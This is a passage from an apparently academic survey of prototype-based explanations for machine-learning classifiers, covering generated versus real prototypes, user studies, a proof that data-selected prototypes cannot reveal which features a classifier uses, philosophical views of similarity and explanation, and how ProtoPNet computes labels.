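A classifier whose logit is $x_1x_2$ puts an input in $C$ whenever the two features have the same sign, whatever their sizes. The objective has two equally high maxima, at about $(1.48,\,1.48)$ and $(-1.48,\,-1.48)$, both with a probability of 0.9. With small steps, the search finds the first if $x_1+x_2$ is positive at the start and the second if it is negative. Someone who sees only the first prototype would probably conclude that members of $C$ have two large positive values, but $(-3,-3)$ is also in the class. Even someone who sees both prototypes can't infer the classifier's rule from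 them, because they also fit the rule that the two values must be nearly equal, or that both must be far from zero.

A classifier with the logit $\big(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{2}\big)^2$ has the same two prototypes, also with a probability of 0.9, so you can't tell it from the other classifier by its prototypes. But its logit is never negative, so it puts practically every input in $C$, including $(3,-1)$, which the other classifier rejects.

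Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove a general result of this kind in *Don't trust your eyes*. They imagine a user who knows where a function has its highest and lowest values, and what those values are. She wants to predict whether the function's value at a new input is closer to the highest or the lowest. No prediction method is guaranteed to work for neural networks in general, because there is always another network with the same extremes on which it fails. The same is true even of linear functions with more than one feature.

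This is consistent with the logistic example because the proof confines every feature to values between 0 and 1 and has no length penalty. Under those conditions, the weights $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ both give a maximum at $(1,1)$, so the prototype does not reveal their proportions. Someone explaining an unfamiliar network also usually has no guarantee that it is as simple as the logistic classifier.

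### Realism from a generator

For a classifier of photographs, the plain search produces pictures that Montavon and colleagues describe as mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places. They are mostly grey because the penalty favours inputs close to zero. They look unnatural because the objective doesn't reward resemblance to a photograph. The network learns only from photographs, so its output for other arrangements of pixels could be almost anything, and the search accepts any change that raises the probability.

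One remedy is to replace the length penalty with a density model $p(x)$, which estimates how probable $x$ is as a photograph:

$$\max_x\;\log p(C\mid x)+\log p(x)$$

If both models are accurate, this sum equals $\log p(x\mid C)$ plus a constant, by Bayes' rule. Maximizing it then gives the most probable member of the class, which is much closer to what people mean by "typical" than the input with the highest class probability.

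Another remedy uses an image generator, a network $g$ that turns a list of numbers $z$, called a code, into a picture. A common way to train one is to make it compete with a second network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. In a method that Montavon and colleagues credit to Nguyen and colleagues, the search runs over codes instead of pixels:

$$\max_z\;\log p(C\mid g(z))-\lambda\lVert z\rVert^2$$

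The result is always something the generator can produce. The tutorial compares the three versions on a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier assigned full confidence to every prototype, but only the versions with a density model or a generator produced sharp, realistic digits, so the realism came from the added model.

A generator trained on real images can mislead a viewer about what the classifier detects. Suppose a bird classifier responds only to water. A search without a generator might produce ripples and no bird, an ugly but very informative image. A generator trained on bird photographs would probably add a duck, and a viewer would think the duck mattered. Montavon and colleagues warn that a density model fitted too closely to the data can hide a classifier's faults. They think a rough model that merely favours natural colours can be enough for checking a classifier. If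 the classifier is already known to be right and the aim is to learn about the class, a rough model is riskier than a closely fitted one, because the search may end far from any real data.

They also consider adding a term that keeps the search close to a particular input $x_0$. As this term gets stronger, the prototype turns into $x_0$ itself and no longer provides any information, which limits its use as a local explanation.

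Computing a gradient normally requires access to the classifier's internals. In *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI*, Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues (2020) avoid this with an evolutionary search, which tries out codes and uses the best-scoring ones to choose the next. This makes the method model-agnostic, and it works with generators of images, text or tables. They report that it found prototypes as good as those from a gradient search, and took less time.

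### Prototypes without the training data

Some generators are now good enough to use without any data from the classifier's owner. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses FLUX.1-schnell, a general-purpose text-to-image generator, to make prototypes of the channels in a network's last feature layer. Each channel responds to visual patterns, often a mixture of several, so the method first recombines the channels to separate the patterns as far as possible. It reverses the recombination in the final layer, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. It then adjusts the numerical form of the text prompt until the generated pictures activate one channel much more than the others. To explain the label of a new photograph, it shows the pictures generated for the channels that contributed most to that label.

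The method needs access to the network's internals. If the predictions are unchanged, the explained network is equivalent to the original, but a generated picture may still not show what activates the channel in real photographs.

In an online study, participants saw two explanations of the same photograph and chose the one that matched it better. The prompts for one explanation started as the names of the classes that most activated the channels, and the prompts for the other started as random class names. For photographs of everyday objects and animals, participants chose the first explanation 73% of the time. The corresponding figures were 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, which both take their prototypes from real images. Accuracy was lower for photographs of bird species, which look much more alike.

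The 73% is weak evidence that participants understood the classifier. A generator whose prompt started as "tortoise" will probably draw something like a tortoise even if the channel responds to something else, so participants could choose correctly just by recognising the animal. Each participant also judged only three photographs from the everyday set. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on what the generator can draw, and recommend a specialised generator for specialised subjects.

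### Separating the generator from the classifier

*Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022) describes a way to tell which features of a generated picture come from the classifier. The method, ClaDec, trains a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct images from the output of one of the classifier's layers. Details that the classifier has discarded by that layer are missing from the reconstruction or look like an average of the class. But the decoder can also blur images itself, so Schneider and Vlachos train a reference network with the same architecture only to reproduce images. If a detail is missing from ClaDec's picture but present in the reference picture, they attribute the loss to the classifier.

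Schneider and Vlachos compared these reconstructions with the prototypes of an earlier network that learns 15 prototypes in training and uses them to classify. For handwritten digits and clothing, both kinds of picture left out details such as texture and stripes, which suggests that neither classifier needed them. The learned prototypes were not especially typical. One "7" had small unusual marks, and a handbag had a much shorter handle than the average of about 100 handbags they inspected. They point out that the network combines several prototypes to reach a label, so no single prototype has to contain everything common in its class. They compared only a few pictures by eye, but the result is a good reason to check a learned prototype against the data before calling it typical.

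Another of their experiments shows that readability and usefulness to a classifier can conflict. They trained the decoder to produce pictures that the original classifier would label correctly, and varied the weight given to resembling the input. With no weight on resemblance, people couldn't recognise the pictures, yet a new classifier trained on them reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 88% for one trained on the most faithful reconstructions. A small weight on resemblance made the shapes recognisable again with almost no loss of accuracy.

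In a user study, 59 people, most of whom knew nothing about deep learning, described the differences between photographs of clothing and ClaDec's reconstructions. Schneider and Vlachos judged 98% of the 295 descriptions valid, and two thirds mentioned overall shape. The participants did not see the reference pictures or try to predict the classifier's labels, so the study shows that people can interpret the reconstructions, but not that they can use them to predict those labels.

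### Whether people learn more from generated images

Two experiments tested prediction, using real images for comparison. Both studied feature maps in Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. A feature map is a group of units that detect the same pattern at different positions in the image.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed ten participants reference images that activated a feature map very strongly or very weakly. The references were either generated images or real photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the feature map more. They were right 82% of the time with generated references and 92% with real ones, compared with 50% for guessing. With real references they were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when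 they answered correctly.

A second experiment with 23 participants gave a similar result, and experts did not do significantly better than laypeople. With a single reference image, which is closer to the usual prototype explanation, accuracy fell to about 65% for generated images and 73% for real ones. Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by choosing new photographs from opposite extremes of activation, so people would probably do worse in practice. Testing on photographs may have favored the real references, but it seems fair because a classifier of photographs has to deal with photographs.

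Supporters of generated images could reply that the images are most useful for isolating what causes a unit to activate. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, for example, so photographs alone may not reveal which of the two a unit detects. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with 323 online participants. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a feature map and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the feature map more.

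Accuracy was about 68% with generated references, between 66% and 67% with real photographs or other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. Always choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible would have scored 63%. The two lead researchers did only slightly better than the online participants. Generated images therefore had no measurable advantage over real photographs on the question people recommend them for, although real photographs weren't much help either.

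Neither experiment tested prototypes of whole classes. Geirhos and colleagues did, without human participants. They generated an image for each class of Inception V1 and compared how the network processed these images and photographs. They measured the similarity of the activations in each layer, on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. A generated image and a photograph of its class scored close to 0 for the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. So the network may process a generated cat largely differently from a real one, even though it confidently classifies both as cats.

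They also showed that someone with access to a network can modify it so that its feature visualisations show arbitrary pictures, with almost no change in how it classifies photographs. They advise using feature visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and showing real examples beside them.

### Choosing between real and generated prototypes

Real prototypes are the better default when suitable data are available and the explainer is allowed to show them. In both experiments, people predicted a network's behaviour at least as well with real images as with generated ones. A real prototype also resembles the inputs the classifier will receive in use, and viewers don't have to wonder which parts of it came from an image generator.

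Generated prototypes are useful when there are no data to show, or when the explainer suspects that the data don't cover everything the classifier accepts. If every photograph of water in a collection includes a bird, no real prototype can show that the classifier would accept the water alone. A generated image of only ripples would suggest this, and the explainer could then photograph empty ponds and see how the classifier labels them. For this purpose, a plain search or a rough density model may be more useful than a generator that produces realistic birds.

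Anyone who shows a generated prototype should label it as generated and name the generator. It also makes sense to run the search from several starting points, as the example with the logit $x_1x_2$ shows, and to display every clearly different result. Another check, based on ClaDec's reference network, is to show what the generator produces when the search doesn't use the classifier. Any feature that also appears in those images probably comes from the generator.

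Generating prototypes does not by itself solve the hospital's privacy problem, because a generator trained on patients' scans may reproduce one of them almost exactly. A general-purpose generator that has never seen the hospital's records avoids this risk, but it may produce poor medical scans.

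## What a prototype does not say about the reasons for a classification

A prototype may not show which of its features the classifier used, even if it is a well-chosen photograph or a carefully generated picture. For prototypes selected from data, we can prove this with an example small enough to check by hand.

### Two classifiers with the same prototypes

We describe each bird photograph by two features. The shape $s$ is 1 if the bird is built like a duck and 0 if it is built like a sparrow. The background $b$ is 1 for water and 0 for land. The shape classifier $h_S$ labels a photograph "waterbird" exactly when $s=1$, and the background classifier $h_B$ does so exactly when $b=1$.

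The collection $D$ contains a thousand photographs, and in all of them the ducks are on water and the sparrows on land. The argument has three steps:

1. Since $s=b$ in every photograph, $h_S$ and $h_B$ return the same label for everything in $D$.
2. A selection method that uses a classifier only through these labels works from the photographs, the labels, a distance $d$ between photographs, and settings such as the number of prototypes.
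3. All of these are the same for both classifiers, so the method returns the same prototypes for both.

If we write the method, with its settings, as a function $A$, this means

$$A\big(D,\,h_S(D),\,d\big)=A\big(D,\,h_B(D),\,d\big)$$

If the method makes random choices, it produces the same prototypes for both classifiers when it uses the same random numbers, so any given set of prototypes is equally likely for both.

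The proof covers k-medoids, covering with balls, MMD-critic and ProtoDash, as long as the distance or kernel comes from the inputs and not from the classifier. Adding prototypes, criticisms or more photographs of the same sort doesn't distinguish the two classifiers, because their labels still match. Measuring fidelity doesn't distinguish them either, because it uses the same labels. A decision tree trained on these labels would also come out the same for both classifiers, so the problem is not limited to prototypes.

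Suppose a viewer sees a picture of a mallard on a lake and concludes that the classifier recognises ducks. Her conclusion is true of $h_S$ but not of $h_B$, and she cannot tell from the picture which of the two classifiers she has.

The classifiers disagree about a duck asleep on a lawn, which has $s=1$ and $b=0$. The shape classifier labels it "waterbird" and the background classifier labels it "landbird". The mallard on the lake is $(1,1)$ and a typical landbird, a sparrow on a branch, is $(0,0)$, so the duck on the lawn differs from each prototype in exactly one feature. We could try to break the tie with a weighted distance:

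$$d(x,x')=w_s\,|s-s'|+w_b\,|b-b'|$$

The duck is then at distance $w_b$ from the mallard and $w_s$ from the sparrow, so it is closer to the mallard exactly when $w_s>w_b$. To predict the label from the prototypes, a reader therefore has to decide which feature counts for more, which is what she wanted to learn from the explanation. With a distance on raw pixels, the background will often count for more because it fills more of the picture, whichever classifier is being explained.

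The user of a spam filter could ask what distinguishes spam from other email, or how the filter distinguishes them. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues point out in *What do algorithms explain?* (2024) that these are separate questions, and that the first need not concern the filter. In $D$, shape and background both distinguish the waterbirds from the landbirds, but each classifier uses only one of them. Renftle and colleagues add that explaining one email's label without relying on the label requires knowing at least partly how the filter works. If the filter goes by the sender's domain, the explanation is that the email came from a certain domain. Similarly, someone can explain the label of the duck on the lawn by its background only if she already knows that the classifier goes by backgrounds.

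### Where the proof stops

The proof requires shape and background to match in every photograph. Suppose instead that, of 100 photographs, 48 show a duck on water, 48 a sparrow on land, two a duck on land and two a sparrow beside water. Each classifier labels 50 photographs "waterbird", and 48 of these are the same for both. With one prototype per class, k-medoids still picks a duck on water for both classifiers. But the photographs in the class that are furthest from this prototype are ducks on land for the shape classifier and sparrows beside water for the background classifier. If the explainer shows one of them as a criticism, the viewer can tell the classifiers apart.

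The proof also does not apply to anyone who can try new inputs. Räz notes that a person with only black-box access can still feed the classifier new data and study how it behaves. One photograph of a duck on a lawn is enough to decide between $h_S$ and $h_B$. Generated prototypes can also help, because the search that produces them tries inputs outside the collection. In the earlier logistic example, a feature that the classifier ignored had a value of zero in the generated prototype. However, an image generator trained on $D$, where every duck is on water, will probably produce a duck on water for both classifiers.

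Finally, a method may use the classifier's internal structure. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes case-based explanation as using the trained model itself to measure distance, to find the training cases most similar to a new one. The tree-space distance does this for random forests. Suppose each classifier is a forest whose trees split only on that classifier's one feature. In both forests, two ducks on water share every leaf, and a duck on water never shares a leaf with a sparrow on land. All the distances within $D$ are therefore the same for both forests, and k-medoids again returns the same prototypes.

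The forests differ only on new inputs. The shape forest puts the duck on the lawn at distance 0 from the mallard and 1 from the sparrow, and the background forest does the reverse. An explainer who reports these distances provides the missing information, but one who shows only the pictures does not. With neural network embeddings, the prototypes themselves might differ, since real photographs vary in many more ways than these pictures do, but the viewer would still have to work out what the difference meant.

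Pairings as perfect as the one in $D$ are probably rare in real collections, but the argument still holds if the photographs on which two classifiers disagree are too few or too unusual to become prototypes.

### Counting what the examples leave open

With more features, we can count how many explanations each example rules out. Imagine a classifier that has a mallard as its prototype and seven yes-or-no features to compare. It labels a photograph "waterbird" if the photograph agrees with the mallard on every feature in some set $S$, and "landbird" otherwise. A viewer knows that the classifier works like this, but not which features are in $S$. She then sees two more photographs with their labels:

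| Feature | Mallard ("waterbird") | Swan ("waterbird") | Duck on a lawn ("landbird") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | yes | yes | yes |
| Flat bill | yes | yes | yes |
| Folded wings | yes | yes | yes |
| Water in the background | yes | yes | no |
| Short neck | yes | no | yes |
| Dark plumage | yes | no | yes |
| Sunshine | yes | no | no |

$S$ contains at least one of the seven features, so there are $2^7-1=127$ possible sets. The mallard does not reduce this number, because it matches itself on every feature.

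The swan and the mallard have the same label but differ in neck, plumage and sunshine, so none of those three features can be in $S$. The four features the birds share give $2^4-1=15$ possible non-empty sets.

The classifier gave the duck on the lawn the other label, so the duck must differ from the mallard on at least one feature in $S$. It differs on water and sunshine, and the swan example already ruled out sunshine, so $S$ must contain water. The viewer now knows one feature that the classifier uses. Each of the other three shared features may or may not be in $S$, which leaves $2^3=8$ possible sets.

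She needed the swan for this, because the mallard and the duck alone would have left 96 sets, some with water, some with sunshine and some with both.

A third waterbird with the same four values would have left all 15 sets in place, and typical members of a class tend to be alike in this way. An unusual waterbird can rule out some of the sets. A gull on the water with webbed feet and folded wings but no flat bill would leave seven, one fewer than the duck on the lawn leaves. But other waterbirds can only show which features the classifier does not need. As long as all the waterbirds on display share at least two features, $S$ might contain only one of those features, so the viewer can't be sure that it contains any particular one. With the duck on the lawn, she can be sure that $S$ contains the water, so she learns more about the reasons for the classification than she would from another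 typical waterbird.

The contrasting example has to be a close one. If $a$ features are still possible and an example from the other class differs from the prototype on $c$ of them, the number of sets left is

$$2^a-2^{a-c}$$

With $a=4$, this gives 8, 12, 14 and 15 sets for differences in one, two, three and four features. A sparrow on a branch with folded wings shares only the wings with the mallard, so it leaves 14 of the 15 sets and rules out only that the classifier looks at the wings alone. This counts against the earlier advice to answer "why not landbird?" with a typical landbird. A photograph that narrowly failed to be a waterbird would be much more useful.

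If the viewer can make her own pictures, she can find out which features are in $S$ by changing the mallard one feature at a time. The label changes exactly when the changed feature is in $S$, so seven altered pictures are enough. The values in $S$ are a sufficient subset, because they guarantee the label "waterbird" whatever the other features are. Some methods search for sufficient subsets in other kinds of classifier.

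The small numbers in this example depend on what the viewer knew at the start. Seven yes-or-no features allow 128 inputs, and two labels can be assigned to them in $2^{128}$ ways. If she knows nothing about the form of the classifier, each labelled photograph halves the number of possibilities, whether it is typical or not. After three photographs, $2^{125}$ would remain, about $4\times10^{37}$.

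### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman makes a more general objection to explaining things by similarity. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he argues that calling two things similar conveys almost nothing until someone specifies how they are similar.

Goodman considers the proposal that two things are more alike the more properties they share. He treats a property as the class of things that have it. In a universe of $n$ things, any two of them belong together to $2^{n-2}$ classes, so every pair shares the same number of properties. By this count, the photograph of the brown bird at the pond is as similar to a sparrow on a branch as it is to the mallard. Counting only important properties would distinguish between pairs, but importance changes with the context and with people's interests. The phrase "is similar to", he writes, is "little more than a blank to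 be filled". In his example of luggage at an airport, the pilot cares about its weight and a passenger about its owner and destination, so they would disagree about which bags are alike.

Stating how two things are similar creates another difficulty. Saying that two things are similar in having webbed feet only means that both have webbed feet. If an explainer tells the woman with the pond photograph that her bird resembles the mallard in its webbed feet, the explainer could just as well say "because it has webbed feet" and leave out the mallard.

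This criticism seems too harsh for image classifiers. A network may respond to a pattern that has no name, and pointing to it in a photograph may be the only practical way to show it to someone. The prototype is then useful as an illustration of the pattern. But someone has to find the pattern first, and the prototype doesn't help with that.

In another of Goodman's examples, one disc is half red and half blue, another is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Any two of them share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. The prototypes of a class can be related in the same way. A viewer who assumes that a single feature explains the label will look for one that doesn't exist, or settle on an irrelevant one that appears in every picture, such as the grass.

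Psychologists were reluctant to give up similarity because so many of their theories depend on it. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept that similarity is flexible but argue that comparing two things largely determines which respects matter. They asked 24 students to list what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous. One shape, for example, could be seen as having three or four prongs, and a student saw it beside a shape that clearly had three or one that clearly had four. On average, about 16 of the 24 students described the ambiguous drawing in a way that matched its companion, and about five described it the opposite way.

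Medin and colleagues also discuss a study in which Amos Tversky asked people which country was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Poland, then communist, made people think of political systems, whereas Norway made them think of geography. Such results show that judgements of similarity vary systematically, so people can often understand a comparison without being told which respects matter. *The role of similarity in categorization* likewise concludes that similarity is constrained enough to explain many categories at least partly.

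This is a good reply to the charge that similarity is empty, but it doesn't help the prototype explanation. Medin and colleagues studied the respects that people settle on when they compare two things, and a viewer's comparison of two pictures doesn't affect which respects the classifier used. If anything, the experiments give an explainer reason to be careful. The bird in the pond photograph may be blurred or half hidden, and a viewer who compares it with a mallard may start to see a duck's bill she would otherwise have missed. The other pictures on the screen may also affect which features she thinks matter, much as Norway did. These experiments didn't use a classifier's prototypes, so both effects are guesses here, but they are easy to test.

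People don't always classify things by resemblance. In an experiment by Lance Rips that Medin and colleagues describe, participants imagined an object three inches across. They thought it was more similar to a quarter than to a pizza, but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because pizzas come in many sizes and quarters in only one. Comparing the object with a prototype of each would have led to the wrong answer, because a single example doesn't show how much the members of a class vary.

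### What an answer has to favour

The question "why 'waterbird' rather than 'landbird'?" has a standard analysis in philosophy. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), van Fraassen says that a why-question has three components:

$$Q=\langle P_k,\,X,\,R\rangle$$

The topic $P_k$ is the fact to be explained. The contrast class $X$ is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, and the person asking assumes that the topic is the only true member. The relevance relation $R$ determines what sort of reason she is asking for. When someone asks why Adam ate the apple, she may want to know why he didn't eat a pear, and the answer could be that Eve offered him an apple. Or she may want to know why he didn't refuse it, in which case she is probably asking about his motives.

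For the pond photograph, the topic is that the classifier returned "waterbird", and the contrast class also contains "landbird". If the woman is asking what in her picture made the classifier return "waterbird" rather than "landbird", only features of her picture are relevant under $R$. The fact that a mallard on a lake is a typical waterbird is not a feature of her picture, so it doesn't answer her question.

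Van Fraassen also proposes that a good answer shifts probability towards the topic and away from its alternatives. When we judge an answer this way, we have to set aside our knowledge of the outcome, because otherwise the topic is already certain and no answer could make it more probable.

We can apply this test to the duck on the lawn. A viewer thinks $h_S$ and $h_B$ equally likely, so she gives "waterbird" a probability of 1/2. She then sees the prototypes $M$ that an explainer selected from $D$. By Bayes' rule,

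$$P(h_S\mid M)=\frac{P(M\mid h_S)\,P(h_S)}{P(M\mid h_S)\,P(h_S)+P(M\mid h_B)\,P(h_B)}$$

According to the proof, $P(M\mid h_S)=P(M\mid h_B)$, so these terms cancel, and both $P(h_S\mid M)$ and the probability of "waterbird" remain 1/2. If someone tells her instead that the classifier looks only at shape, the probability of "waterbird" rises to 1, which is the best an answer can do by van Fraassen's standard.

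The prototypes do better with a more ordinary photograph, such as one of a duck on a pond. A viewer who didn't know what the class contained would think "waterbird" more likely after seeing the mallard prototype. This gives her a good reason to expect the label, but not to think that the duck contributed more to the classification than the pond did. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* describes explaining, roughly, as showing what picked out the actual fact from among the alternatives, which takes more than a reason to expect that fact.

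The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon object that van Fraassen's theory needs some restriction on the relevance relation $R$, because without one almost anything could count as an explanation. With prototypes, for example, we could let $R$ admit typical members of the same class, and then the mallard would explain the label by definition. It is hard to say what the restriction should be in science, but for a classifier a reasonable candidate is that a reason for a label must be something the classifier used. We can test this at least partly by changing a feature and running the classifier again.

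### When the comparison is part of the computation

Some classifiers do label each input by its nearest stored prototype, so the input's resemblance to that prototype is part of how they work.

This is a strong reply, but the comparison still depends on the weights in the distance. Suppose a classifier stores the mallard on the lake and the sparrow on the branch, and uses the weighted distance from before with $w_s=3$ and $w_b=1$. The duck on the lawn is at distance 1 from the mallard and 3 from the sparrow, so the classifier labels it "waterbird". If the weights are swapped, the label becomes "landbird". Both versions have the same prototypes and would display the same pictures.

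The difference is easy to report when the distance is a sum over features. The duck's distance to the sparrow minus its distance to the mallard is

$$w_s-w_b=3-1=2$$

The shape contributes 3 in favour of "waterbird" and the background contributes 1 against it. The two pictures alone show the viewer which prototype was nearest but not why. Adding these numbers completes the explanation and lets her predict how the classifier would label a sparrow on a lake.

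A classifier that measures distance between embeddings, such as the KMEx models described earlier, does not allow such a simple breakdown, because the numbers in an embedding usually don't correspond to anything a person would recognise in the photograph.

### What prototypes do reveal

Karolczak and Stefanowski defend prototypes as a first step in examining a classifier of tabular data, to be followed by methods that deal with individual features. They organise their defence around what they call the Geometric Validity Triad, which pictures inputs as points in a space and assigns a method to each of three aspects of that space:

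- **The axes** are the features. Feature attributions show which of them matter to the classifier.
- **The boundary** separates one class from another. Counterfactual explanations explore it by looking for the smallest change to an input that would change its label.
- **The manifold** is the region where real data lie. Prototypes show what the data there are like, and whether a new input belongs among them.

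Karolczak and Stefanowski argue for including the manifold because the other methods can ignore it. A search for the smallest change may suggest an applicant who could not exist, such as a ten-year-old with a PhD. A feature attribution can assign scores to an input that resembles nothing in the data, without any sign that something is wrong. They argue that an input far from every prototype gives an immediate warning that the classifier may be guessing.

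The duck on the lawn illustrates their point. Every photograph in $D$ matches one of the two prototypes exactly, but the duck differs from both. A viewer can't tell from this which label the duck will get, but she can tell that it is a new kind of case and that the data provide no evidence about how to classify it. A careful user would then check the label herself, and these are the cases on which $h_S$ and $h_B$ disagree.

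Whether there is a warning depends on which distance is used, though. In the tree space of the shape forest, the duck on the lawn is at distance 0 from the mallard, because the forest doesn't use the background. So the distance that best reflects how the classifier works gives no warning, while an ordinary distance on the two features does. Someone who wants prototypes both to explain the classifier and to warn about unfamiliar inputs may have to measure both distances. They also have to choose the distance beyond which an input counts as unfamiliar, and with too few prototypes even common inputs will seem unfamiliar.

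Karolczak and Stefanowski make the stronger claim that prototypes can confirm that a model is working between known examples and not relying on spurious correlations in regions with little data. But the spurious correlation in our example is in the region with the most data. Ducks on lakes are the most familiar photographs in $D$, and the background classifier labels them all correctly for the wrong reason. Being close to a prototype shows that an input is familiar, but not that the classifier used relevant features to label it.

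Karolczak and Stefanowski also suggest that a prototype can prompt a user to think harder, because she will stop and investigate if it conflicts with her own idea of the class. This should work when a classifier's mistakes are common enough to appear among its prototypes, as when it offers a sparrow beside a pond as a typical waterbird. But a prototype that looks right gives her no reason to investigate, and a mallard on a lake looks right whether the classifier uses the mallard or the lake. Karolczak and Stefanowski describe the psychological benefits as largely unproven in practice, so experiments with users are needed to test them.

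They also think prototypes can help people get a different decision. A counterfactual explanation may give a refused loan applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval, but making only that change would leave her so close to the boundary that a small drop in income could reverse the decision. A typical approved applicant is a safer target. If she matched that person's record in every column, the classifier would receive the same input and return the same label. But much of the effort may be unnecessary. At the bank described earlier, every approved applicant owns a home, but if the classifier uses only income, she could spend years saving for a house that makes no difference to the decision.

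Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge that prototypes viewed alone may oversimplify a complicated boundary, and they would prefer an interactive display that lets a user move from prototypes to the effects of individual features. They also prefer prototypical parts to whole records. A record may have 500 columns, too many to take in at a glance, while a part gives ranges of values for only a few. Their example of a part describes a home of at least 250 square metres, within two kilometres of the centre and built in 2020 or later, which a person might recognise as a luxury property. If a bank's model combined an applicant's ID number with the time of day, an auditor could see at once that something was wrong.

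A part like this supplies much of what a whole prototype lacks, because it specifies how an input has to resemble the prototype. By their account, nobody has yet built a network that reliably finds such parts in tables, where columns have no natural order and mix numbers with categories. Most work on part-prototypes has been on image classifiers, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph belong together and a part can be a patch of the image.

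## Prototypes of image parts, and checks that the model used those parts

A part-prototype network labels a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. It might label the pond photograph "waterbird" because one patch resembles a mallard's bill in the training data and another resembles a gull's foot. This explanation identifies both the parts that mattered and the examples they resemble. It could therefore distinguish the shape classifier from the background classifier, whose explanation would show a patch of water.

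The comparisons have to be part of the classifier's own computation, so the classifier needs a special architecture and has to be trained with it from the start. As with KMEx, the explanations apply only to the labels the new network assigns, not to those of an ordinary network already in use.

### How ProtoPNet computes a label

Many part-prototype networks build on ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, tested on photographs of 200 bird species. It computes a label in five steps:

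1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patch embeddings. Each embedding is a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version.
2. Each species has ten prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. ProtoPNet computes the squared distance $d^2=\lVert z-p\rVert^2$ between every patch embedding $z$ and every prototype $p$.
3. It converts each squared distance into a similarity score, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero:

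$$s=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest score among the 49 patches.
5. For each species, it multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total becomes the label.

With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, an exact match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 0.1 scores $\log(1.1/0.1001)\approx 2.40$, and a squared distance of 1 scores $\log(2/1.0001)\approx 0.69$.

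Suppose a small ProtoPNet has one prototype for each of our two classes, a mallard's bill for "waterbird" and a sparrow's head for "landbird". In the pond photograph, the patch nearest to the bill prototype is at a squared distance of 0.1, and the patch nearest to the sparrow's head prototype is at a squared distance of 1. If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, the totals are 2.40 for "waterbird" and 0.69 for "landbird". The model converts these totals to probabilities with the softmax function, which gives "waterbird" a probability of $e^{2.40}/(e^{2.40}+e^{0.69})\approx 0.85$. Only the best patch counts for each prototype, so a second, less similar bill in the photograph would not change the totals.

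In an example from Chen and colleagues, the best-matching patch in an image of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow's head. With the same $\varepsilon$, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Seeing both heads and both scores gives a viewer part of the answer to the contrastive question of why the network chose one species rather than the other.

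### Training, projection and the heatmap

The first of three training stages adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together. It penalises wrong labels and rewards the network when each photograph has a patch close to a prototype of its own species and none close to prototypes of other species.

The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from the training photographs of its species, so every prototype can be shown as a patch of a real photograph. The third stage adjusts the weights in the final sum, pushing those between a prototype and other species towards zero, so a bird rarely gains points for one species by lacking a part of another.

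Projection moves the prototypes, so it could change some labels. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct label will stay the same if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest totals are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per species, however, the required gap is more than $20\log 2\approx 13.9$, or odds of over a million to one between the top two species. The theorem therefore covers only the most confident labels, so measuring accuracy after projection is a more useful check.

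On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet's accuracy was between 3.5 percentage points lower and 2.9 points higher than that of the same networks without prototypes. Adding up the totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but the explanation then has thirty prototypes per species. These figures may be slightly too high. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) found that the published code used accuracy on the test photographs to guide training.

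ProtoPNet shows where a prototype matched by enlarging its 7 by 7 grid of scores into a heatmap the size of the photograph, then drawing the smallest box that contains the top 5% of the heatmap's values. It marks the prototype in its training photograph in the same way. For a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues show one box around the head, with a score of 6.499, and another around the wing, with a score of 4.392. The boxes don't show whether two heads match in colour, texture or shape. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tries to add that information.

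Some prototypes are patches of background. Chen and colleagues remove prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species, because these usually show background. In the collection where every duck is on water and every sparrow is on land, this method would not remove a water prototype, because its nearest patches would all come from waterbirds. Keeping that prototype would help anyone auditing the classifier, because a prototype of plain water would reveal that the classifier relies on background.

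### What needs testing

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its final step is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data.

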